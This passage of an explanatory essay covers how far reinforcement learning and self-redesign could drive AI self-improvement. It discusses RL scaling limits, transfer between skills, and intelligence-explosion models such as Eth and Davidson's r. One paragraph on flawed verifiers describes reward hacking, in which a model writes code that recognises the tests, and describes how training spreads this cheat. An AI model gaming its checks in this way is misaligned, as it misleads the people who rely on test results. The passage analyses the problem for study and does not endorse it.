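Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed to get half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The paper's preferred method, ScaleRL, had a *B* of about 2. At that value, twice *C*<sub>mid</sub> gives 80% of the possible gain, four times gives 94%, and ten times gives 99%.

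The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, also closely matched the results of the next 50,000. For the 8-billion-weight model, the ceiling was a success rate of about 61%.

Other changes raised the ceiling. In an early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-weight model's results with a sixth of the RL compute. To keep improving one of its abilities, an AI would therefore have to keep changing the method, the model or the problems.

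These results come mainly from mathematics problems like those in the training set. Success on the training problems can also keep rising after success on new problems has stopped improving. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model with 7 billion weights in 20 passes through the same 7,500 problems. From the fifth pass to the last, its success rate rose from 69% to 77% on those problems but stayed at about 72% on new ones.

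### New ability or greater reliability?

RL clearly makes models more likely to succeed at the first attempt. It might teach them something new, or it might only make them choose more reliably among solutions they could already find. In the second case, training could reduce the need for extra thinking, but it could never produce solutions that extra thinking would not have found.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RL makes models more reliable. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems, giving both versions up to 1,024 attempts per problem in some tests. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion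 weights solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

In the same study, a model's success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

Many mathematics problems have a short numerical answer that a model could guess, so the researchers read the reasoning for 25 very hard problems that an untrained model had solved. They found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. Results were similar in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The untrained model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

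Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that models can learn new ways of reasoning from a teacher, but that the RL methods they tested had not produced any. A seed AI at the frontier has no stronger teacher, except perhaps itself with much more time to think.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They thought earlier studies had stopped training too soon. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and took measures to keep its answers varied and its training stable. Liu's team reported that the trained model found solutions the original could not. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that the evidence of new ability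 came specifically from two-dimensional letter puzzles on which the original model did poorly. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) called the evidence "sharply divided" and cited seven papers on each side.

Later experiments make the strongest version of Yue's claim hard to defend. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a model with 4 billion weights failed every problem in a family of programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After RL in several stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a model that failed two-turn mazes even with 512 attempts, but succeeded about 10% of the time after RL. However, puzzles and mazes have narrow rules, and pre-training may have included few examples of them, leaving more for the models to learn from RL than in ordinary mathematics.

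Chen and colleagues found both effects in the same training run. The model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They attributed this to how RL distributes training across problems. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts is already almost certain to be solved within 256, so more training on it can't add to the number of solvable problems. That training can still make the model repeat the solutions it already produces most often and abandon others.

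They then tried a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes in eight attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by at least one attempt.

| | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Their method | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

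With the method, the model did better with one attempt and no worse with 256. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 is only three problems. On the two other tests, the method roughly matched the original model at 256 attempts but did not clearly beat it, so the experiment is stronger evidence that RL need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve than that RL greatly widens it.

In this version of RL, a model can learn from problems it never solves. Training makes the tokens in every wrong attempt less likely, even when the whole group is wrong. This makes other attempts more likely, and some of them may be right. GRPO can't do this, because it gives every attempt a score of zero when all the attempts in a group get the same reward.

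The result of such comparisons also depends on the number of attempts, because a tiny chance of success is hard to tell from none. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, calls its experiment a decisive sign that RL only makes models more reliable. But the evidence is thin, because the experiment used one model and 30 problems, and its gain of 4.8 points at 4 to 16 attempts amounts to one or two problems.

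Greater reliability can produce something very like a new ability. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps in a row, and the model gets each one right half the time. It would need about a billion attempts on average to find the proof. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, about 4% of attempts succeed, so it needs only about 24. The model could already do each step, but now it can find the proof in a practical number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a similar explanation, in which RL improves steps that the model can already do and so lets it complete chains of reasoning that it couldn't before.

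Training still needs some successes to reward. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of completing a 30-step proof, it will almost never succeed, so training would have to start with shorter proofs or reward partial progress. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that RL can help create abilities, but attributes them to the whole system, including the search, interaction or new information that leads the model to behaviour it would otherwise almost never produce. In AlphaGo Zero, for example, search proposed moves that the network would rarely have chosen, and training then taught the network to choose them regularly.

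### Models that write their own lessons

In the methods described so far, people design the training and the model supplies the attempts. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced SEAL, a method that gives the model part of the design work. The model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", a set of training examples and, in some experiments, instructions for how to train on them. Software uses the self-edit to train a copy of the model, then tests the copy. If the copy does well, RL makes the model more likely to write similar self-edits.

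In one experiment, a model read a passage and wrote down what followed from it. After training on these notes, it scored 47.0% on questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. It did slightly better with its own notes than with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The gain is permanent because the information is now in the model's weights. But people supplied the questions used to judge the notes, and the method took a lot of computing power because each candidate set of notes needed its own small training run.

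Test-time training also changes a model's weights, but usually only for a single problem. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied it to the ARC puzzles in 2024. For each puzzle, their software made extra examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the given ones, trained a small set of added weights on them, and then had the model attempt the actual puzzle. It discarded the added weights before starting the next puzzle.

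An adjustment that helps with one puzzle could hurt on another, which is a reason to discard it afterwards. Because the method discards its adjustments, it can change the model's weights without producing a permanent gain. An AI could keep the adjustments, but it would need to tell which ones were worth keeping and combine them without damage.

### What stops the loop

**Unreliable checking.** Without a verifier, the model has to judge its own answers. One substitute is to reward whichever answer it gives most often across several attempts at a problem. This works when the most common answer is right. When it is wrong, training makes it still more common, until the right answer hardly ever appears. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable verifiers, cites work on detecting and limiting this "correct-answer extinction".

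A flawed verifier can do more damage in training than in ordinary use. Suppose a programming task is too hard for the model, but one attempt in 16 passes by writing code that recognises the tests. That attempt earns the only reward in its group, so GRPO gives it a score of 15/16 and every honest failure −1/16. Training on these scores makes the model more likely to cheat again, whereas in a search the cheat would have spoiled only one answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of reward hacking as the common failure in training research and coding agents, and says that the difficulty of checking their behaviour often limits these agents more than their raw ability does. The problem would be severe for an AI learning to do research, because nobody has an automatic test for a good research idea.

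**Forgetting.** Training on one skill changes weights that other skills use, so a model may get worse at them. In SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues found that as the model absorbed one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages became less accurate. Silver and colleagues saw no such forgetting in AlphaGo Zero, but that system had only one game to learn. Developers can mix older material into the training, as DeepSeek did with its non-reasoning examples, but this takes extra compute. They can also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, though this can limit how well it learns the new skill.

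**Loss of variety.** A model that trains on its own output tends to lose whatever it rarely produces. If it uses an unusual method of proof in 1% of its attempts, a sample of 100 attempts will contain no example of the method about 37% of the time. The next version then has no example to learn from, and later rounds of training rarely bring the method back. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the extreme form of this loss "model collapse". They trained each generation of a model on text from the one before, and the output became steadily less varied and less accurate.

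Checking the answers removes errors, but it doesn't bring back lost variety. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, standard RL between the fifth and the twentieth pass raised the average first-attempt score on two difficult tests by only 0.4 points, to 37.7%. Over the same period, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early avoids much of this loss. Keeping human-written material in the training data also helps, but there will be little such material in a field where the model has gone beyond human work.

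**Suitable problems run out.** GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if the group contains both successes and failures. With 16 attempts per group, about 99% of groups contain both when the success rate is 25%, but fewer than 2% do when it is 0.1% or 99.9%. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. In Chen and colleagues' run, problems that the model solved at least seven times in eight grew from 16% of the training to 64%. Khatri and colleagues got a higher ceiling by permanently dropping every problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time, but someone then has to supply harder ones.

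AlphaGo Zero never had this shortage, because its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did. In mathematics and programming, a model can write new problems itself, and constructing a hard problem with a checkable answer is often easier than solving one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects AI-made training material to become more important once models pass the best human experts, because developers can then no longer collect better examples from people. The AI has to make them by thinking for longer than usual, which takes considerable compute. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it. It also notes that, with current methods, training material made entirely by AI often works less well than a mixture that includes some human work.

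## Does strengthening one ability make the whole system more intelligent?

Training can build a gain into a model's weights, but the gain is often in one ability. If intelligence means success in a wide range of environments, getting better at geometry makes a model much more intelligent only if it helps the model with other things. That would happen if most tasks needed geometry, or if the model could use geometry to improve its other abilities.

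### Weak links

Suppose a task has ten steps, a system does each one correctly with probability 0.9, and a single mistake spoils the result. The system succeeds with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If its developers perfect one step, the chance of success rises only to 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 39%. If they instead raise the probability for every step to 0.95, the chance of success rises to 60%.

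Improving all ten steps takes more total improvement than improving one, so a fair comparison has to use the same amount of compute for both. Suppose each step starts with one unit of compute, and ten times as much compute halves a step's error rate, roughly as in the power law for repeated attempts. With 100 units, the developers can give ten to each step, and the whole task then succeeds 60% of the time. If they instead leave nine steps with one unit each and give the other 91 to a single step, that step's error rate falls from 10% to about 2.6%, and the whole task succeeds only 38% of the time.

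Concentrating compute on one step works much better when that step is far worse than the rest. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 30% of the time, the task succeeds 27% of the time. Raising the weak step to 90% raises the task's success rate to 82%, while perfecting one of the strong steps adds less than half a percentage point.

Present models' abilities are uneven enough for this to matter. GPT-6 Astra could settle open conjectures, but at low effort it did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games until it had software that kept a better record of its earlier work. Poor record-keeping had apparently limited its other abilities.

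Mistakes often do less harm in real tasks than the formula implies, because a system that checks its work can notice them and repeat the step. Some tasks also depend on the system's strongest ability rather than its weakest. Suppose a mathematician could prove a theorem by any of ten methods, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 65%. Raising one method's chance to 90% increases the total to 96%, while spreading the same 80 points evenly across all ten increases it to only 86%.

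### Programming and the codic cortex

Programming is the strongest candidate for an ability that can improve the others. A model that is bad at long multiplication can write a program to do it, and an AI could also rewrite the software it runs on. Yudkowsky gave an example in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory happens to use the old algorithm. If the AI finds a better one, it can install it in itself, which may improve everything it does that relies on memory.

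In 2002, Yudkowsky proposed giving an AI a sense modality for code. A sense modality turns raw data into features that a mind can use directly. Vision, for example, lets people see a table rather than a mass of coloured points. Human programmers have no such sense for code and must reason about it instead. Yudkowsky compared them to a blind painter without a visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images, who has to draw one pixel at a time. He thought an AI with a sense for code might become better than people at programming before it matched their general intelligence.

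Sotala uses the term "codic cortex" for an ability that would recognise when two different programs do the same thing, much as human vision recognises an object as blue under both yellow and red light. Sotala's example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds a number by calling itself to find the two earlier ones, while an iterative program starts at the beginning and adds its way up. For the fortieth number, a plain recursive program makes hundreds of millions of calls, while the iterative one needs about 40 additions. An AI that saw at once that the programs were equivalent could replace the slow one wherever it appeared.

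Language models learn to program with the same weights they use for everything else, so they have no separate codic cortex, although they may have learned to do some of what one would do.

Sotala also argued that specialised modules are much more effective than general ones, because they can exploit regularities in one kind of problem. Any improvement to a module that designs other modules would therefore have a disproportionate effect, since it could benefit every module designed afterwards. In the ten-step example, a designer that could halve the error rate of any step would raise the success rate from 35% to 60%, but only after redesigning and testing all ten steps.

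Yudkowsky expected that if an AI could improve only a few small components of itself, the further gains would be small compared with the improvements its programmers could make. He compared the mind's subsystems to the organs of a body. Without a heart, the whole body stops working rather than just becoming less efficient.

Earlier attempts were also discouraging. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, called writing more code the most obvious way for a program to extend its abilities, but noted that research on automatic programming had largely died out since the early 1980s. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, while general programs "learned" only when people programmed them. Present models write code far better than the programs Hall could examine, but a trade-off he described still applies to specialised modules. A learner needs some built-in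 bias about what to look for, and a stronger bias makes learning faster but restricts what it can learn.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson doubted that any single improvement could improve everything. He imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve each other, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked why anyone should believe in this plan, and compared it with the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart.

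In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968, the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights to be effective, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

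He thought minds were similar, and compared them with cities. New York works well because of countless details that nobody fully understands, so people don't expect a new theory of cities to produce a city that is suddenly far better than the others. He also pointed out that Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, had concluded from it that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat's next project, Cyc, therefore had people enter common-sense knowledge by hand. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat described computers as "fine idiot savants" that lack the millions of pieces of general knowledge people share.

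Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, not a store of things already learned. He suggested replacing all the English names in a program with meaningless symbols to see what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, but he thought the test would show that Cyc contained no knowledge of the real world. Hanson objected that people couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced all their words with random symbols.

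Yudkowsky also thought that Engelbart's case was too different, because better tools had not changed his team's brains, whereas an AI could change the algorithms it thinks with. By 2011, Hanson thought the main question was how many powerful insights into thinking in general were left to discover. He expected few, because studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements.

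Evidence from language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. As one would expect if Yudkowsky was right, a general learning procedure gave the models abilities in law, chemistry and programming without a separate design for each. Facts entered by hand contributed little. But the procedure needed an enormous amount of human writing, so the models also acquired the large stock of separate knowledge that Hanson considered essential.

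### What spreads from one skill to another

Game programs show that an AI can become superhuman at one task without getting better at others. AlphaGo Zero's network can only evaluate Go positions and moves, so it cannot attempt any other task. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same procedure, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Improving the learning procedure could therefore help with all three games, while more training in Go improved only the Go network.

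In a language model, an improvement might spread further because the abilities share their weights. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training two versions of a 14-billion-weight model on mathematics alone. They trained one to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model and the other by reinforcement learning (RL) on the same problems. The table shows average scores on three groups of four tests.

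| | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for other reasoning after RL, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Both methods improved mathematics by a similar amount, but imitation made the model much worse at other tasks. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, and its programming score from 29.7% to 21.9%. With RL, instruction-following stayed at about 70% and programming rose to 40.6%. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much less than imitation did. This makes sense, because in RL a model learns from its own attempts without having to copy another model's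 style.

The gain in other reasoning is less general than the average suggests. About two thirds of it comes from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the average gain falls from 21 points to less than 10. The original model may also have done badly on some tests because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Huan and colleagues also examined over 20 other reasoning models, and for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields.

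*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that RL on finding counterexamples to mathematical statements raised a small model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83% to 88%. Better formatting cannot explain this gain, because the original model already formatted its answers correctly. Imitation alone brought no improvement. But the gain transferred only a short distance, from one kind of mathematics to another.

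Training on other subjects improves some abilities much more than others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Its mathematics score rose by about 20 points whichever subject it trained on, while its logic and puzzle scores each hardly improved unless it trained on that subject. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that even RL on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and programming almost as much as RL on mathematics did. If nearly any training improves mathematics, that training probably brings out skills the model already had from pre-training rather than transferring new ones from another subject.

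For a seed AI, transfer from programming to other abilities matters most, but there is less evidence for it. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to choose the best of several answers. Training on mathematics also made them better at choosing between programs, but training on programs brought only limited improvements in mathematics. The researchers suggest that test suites give a less reliable training signal because they can pass faulty programs and fail correct ones.

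A general habit may transfer to more tasks than knowledge of a subject does. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model practised using a teacher's comments on mathematics problems and then became better at correcting programs over several rounds of feedback, though not at writing them on the first attempt. Many of these experiments used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

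### The common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, which found an average correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

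This might look like evidence that raising one ability raises the rest. A simple version of the statistical model shows why it isn't. Suppose a model's score on test *j*, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

$$x_j = \lambda g + e_j$$

where *g* is the common factor, λ is how strongly the tests depend on it, and *e<sub>j</sub>* is whatever affects only test *j*. If λ is 0.85, any two scores have a correlation of 0.85<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.72, even though no ability affects any other. Training that raises only *e*<sub>1</sub> improves the first score and leaves all the others alone. Training that raises *g* improves them all.

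Model size is probably part of *g*, though the correlations don't show what *g* is. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the common factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of weights. Developers of larger models often use more data and better training methods too, so many abilities rise together, even if strengthening one would not strengthen the others. The common factor is therefore a better argument for spending compute on pre-training, which serves many abilities, than for spending it on one.

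Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement about people. Yudkowsky cited the common factor in human intelligence as a reason to expect powerful insights into how minds work. Hanson replied that this factor could have other causes, such as differences in brain chemistry, people's tendency to marry those similar to themselves, or abilities helping one another. Only the last would mean that strengthening one ability directly strengthens others.

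There may be more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04. The choice of tests also matters. According to the 156-model analysis, many benchmarks measure much the same thing, so a model could look evenly capable and still be poor at basic tasks that the benchmarks leave out.

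### Cognitive training in people

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for decades. They call improvement on tasks similar to the one a person practised near transfer, and improvement on quite different tasks far transfer. *Cognitive Training* combines the results of many meta-analyses and concludes that no kind of cognitive training studied to date leads to far transfer. For example, training working memory may help with other memory tasks without improving reasoning.

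*Does Far Transfer Exist?* reaches a similar conclusion about chess and music. Good chess players and musicians tend to be more intelligent than average, but there is little evidence that chess or music lessons make people more intelligent. Instead, more intelligent people are more likely to take up these activities and do well at them. Like the correlation between benchmark scores, the correlation between chess and general ability is therefore a poor guide to the effects of training.

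Other reviews are less negative. *Training Willpower* examined 16 meta-analyses of training for functions such as working memory and self-control. Ten found significant near transfer, and four found significant far transfer. *Cognitive and Brain Aging* reports that reviews have mainly found small to medium far transfer, including in older people, although several of the new studies it introduces found none.

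The comparison with AI is limited because cognitive training does not change the basic design of a person's brain. Someone who becomes better at chess cannot use that skill to rebuild their memory, but an AI that became better at programming might be able to rebuild its own. The human studies are a good reason not to assume that practicing one skill will improve others, but they are much weaker evidence about an AI that uses one skill to redesign the rest of itself.

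### When one ability deserves most of the compute

For tasks in which every step must succeed, the best use of the next unit of compute depends on proportional gains. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* of the individual steps, so a small increase Δ*p<sub>i</sub>* in one of them raises the whole by the fraction

$$\frac{\Delta p_i}{p_i}$$

If a unit of compute would raise one ability from 50% to 55% or another from 90% to 93%, it should go to the weaker ability, because the relative gain is about 10% rather than 3%. But a weak ability that no longer responds to extra compute should get none, however much it holds the system back. As one ability improves, further gains usually shrink until another ability becomes the better choice, so compute spreads across abilities over time. Compute should stay concentrated on the best method if the system needs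 only one method to work, that method is still improving, and a verifier can recognise a success.

Programming can deserve more than this rule gives it, because it may make work on the other abilities cheaper. Suppose an AI first spends a share *s* of its compute on programming, and this makes the remaining compute *m* times as productive. Leaving aside the direct value of better programming, the AI comes out ahead if

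$$m(1-s) > 1$$

Using 10% of the computing power for programming produces a net gain if it makes the remaining 90% more than 11% more productive, while using half must more than double the productivity of the other half. If progress in the other abilities depends mostly on new data, slow experiments or additional chips, even excellent programming may leave *m* close to 1.

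## Can an AI spend computing power on redesigning itself, and do the gains compound?

An AI that programs well can write and test changes to the software that trains and runs AI systems, including its own. It could then use the improved system to look for further changes. Early writers expected these gains to compound, and researchers have since tried to measure whether they do.

### Good's argument and what it leaves out

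In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design even better ones. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers (2010) explained in *The Singularity* why the process should repeat. If people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it should also be better at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the second will be more intelligent than the first, and the same reasoning applies to the third. Chalmers added that a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could still stop the process.

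The argument doesn't establish how large each step will be. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the human designers.

An explosion therefore needs a stronger assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. As *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes it, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that can be designed. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than people, it can design a machine 10% more intelligent than any that people can design. Each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, and the 25th is almost 11 times as intelligent as the human designers, if intelligence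 can be measured on a scale where such multiples are meaningful. Whether the thesis is true depends on how quickly better designs become harder to find, which Good's argument doesn't cover.

### Faster machines that design faster machines

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a related process in 1985, in which machines become faster and not necessarily cleverer. In a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once AIs do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the two years' worth after that in six months. The total time is

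$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots = 4\ \text{years}$$

so speed would exceed every finite value within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He notes that physics rules out infinite speed, but thinks machines might still go far beyond human speed and intelligence before they reach physical limits.

Manufacturing new processors also takes time. Suppose it adds six months to each doubling, and faster thinking can't shorten that. Ten doublings then take about nine years instead of four, and no doubling takes less than six months. Progress would still be very fast, but would settle into ordinary exponential growth. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. Software doesn't have to be manufactured, which is why most recent versions of the argument are about AIs that improve software on the chips they already have.

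### The return on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper compares self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. For an AI, *k* would be how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. In Yudkowsky's 1998 example, where each gain led to another half as large, *k* was 0.5.

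He described three cases. In the first, *k* is less than one and the process fizzles out. Many problems need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself might gain only log *w*. If it adds that gain to its work and tries again, it gets log(*w* + log *w*), and so on. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive results are

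$$6.9078,\quad 6.9146393,\quad 6.9146461,\ \dots$$

The first reinvestment adds about 0.007 and the second about 0.000007. Each gain is roughly a thousandth of the one before, so *k* is about 0.001. The gains shrink because an extra unit of work raises log *w* by only about 1/*w*.

The series assumes that one unit of improvement adds one unit of work to the original thousand. Suppose instead that each step of improvement takes ten times as much work as the last, but also makes the AI ten times as productive. The returns are still logarithmic, but every step takes the same time. An exponential rise in the work required stops the process only if the AI's productivity rises more slowly.

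In Yudkowsky's second case, *k* is slightly above one. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting its output. The first AIs would contribute only a small part of the world's thinking and would raise the growth rate gradually as they became cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed a view like this to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.

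In the third case, *k* is far above one. Yudkowsky argued that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection for each substantial gain in intelligence. He also pointed out that people could never use the gains from farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its hardware and algorithms. This difference is a reason to expect higher returns for AIs than for people, but it doesn't establish that the returns are above one.

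The time between one gain and the next also matters. In the first artificial nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission caused, was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, and without them *k* would have been 0.9946. Had *k* been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay between gains is worth considering for AI too, because software improvements produce gains much sooner than new chip factories do, though Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI.

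### When AI does all the research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) developed a model whose main quantity can be estimated from past research. They assume that AI does all the research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed.

Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

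Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, so two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed for each doubling keeps growing at this rate, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take eight months. Ideas become harder to find in both examples, but progress speeds up in the second because the AI workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed.

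Eth and Davidson summarise this race in a number *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. For efficiency to double, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the last. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. If nothing else limits them,

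$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 5 doublings in the first year |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 12 doublings in the first year |
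| 1.4 | 1.64 times | 0.82 times | Infinite efficiency after 5.6 months |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | Infinite efficiency after 2.7 months |

Infinite efficiency is impossible, so *r* would have to fall as software approached the hardware's limit. The model can't hold indefinitely, but it may still describe the early doublings. Even with *r* at 0.7, software would become about 32 times as efficient within ten months. Eth and Davidson think this may be comparable to what AI now gains in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. Progress could therefore be rapid for a year even if it later died down.

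### How large is r?

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best data come from Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers. It put *r* at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. None of these fields is very close to current AI research.

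Eth and Davidson guessed that *r* for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4, and lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stops growing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) shows the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
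| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | about 4 |
| The supply of computing power for experiments stops growing | about 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines for which to invent new algorithms | about 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI can do all the research | about 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, so *r* could easily be above or below 1. The adjustments matter more than the data. In the second row, for example, Forethought doubled the estimate as a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 would make the final estimate almost exactly 1.

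The starting point has problems too. The number of researchers in a field is a poor measure of effort if their average ability changes. The analysis also measured how efficiently people can train image recognition models, but the simple model with the papers depends on how efficiently the chips can run AI researchers.

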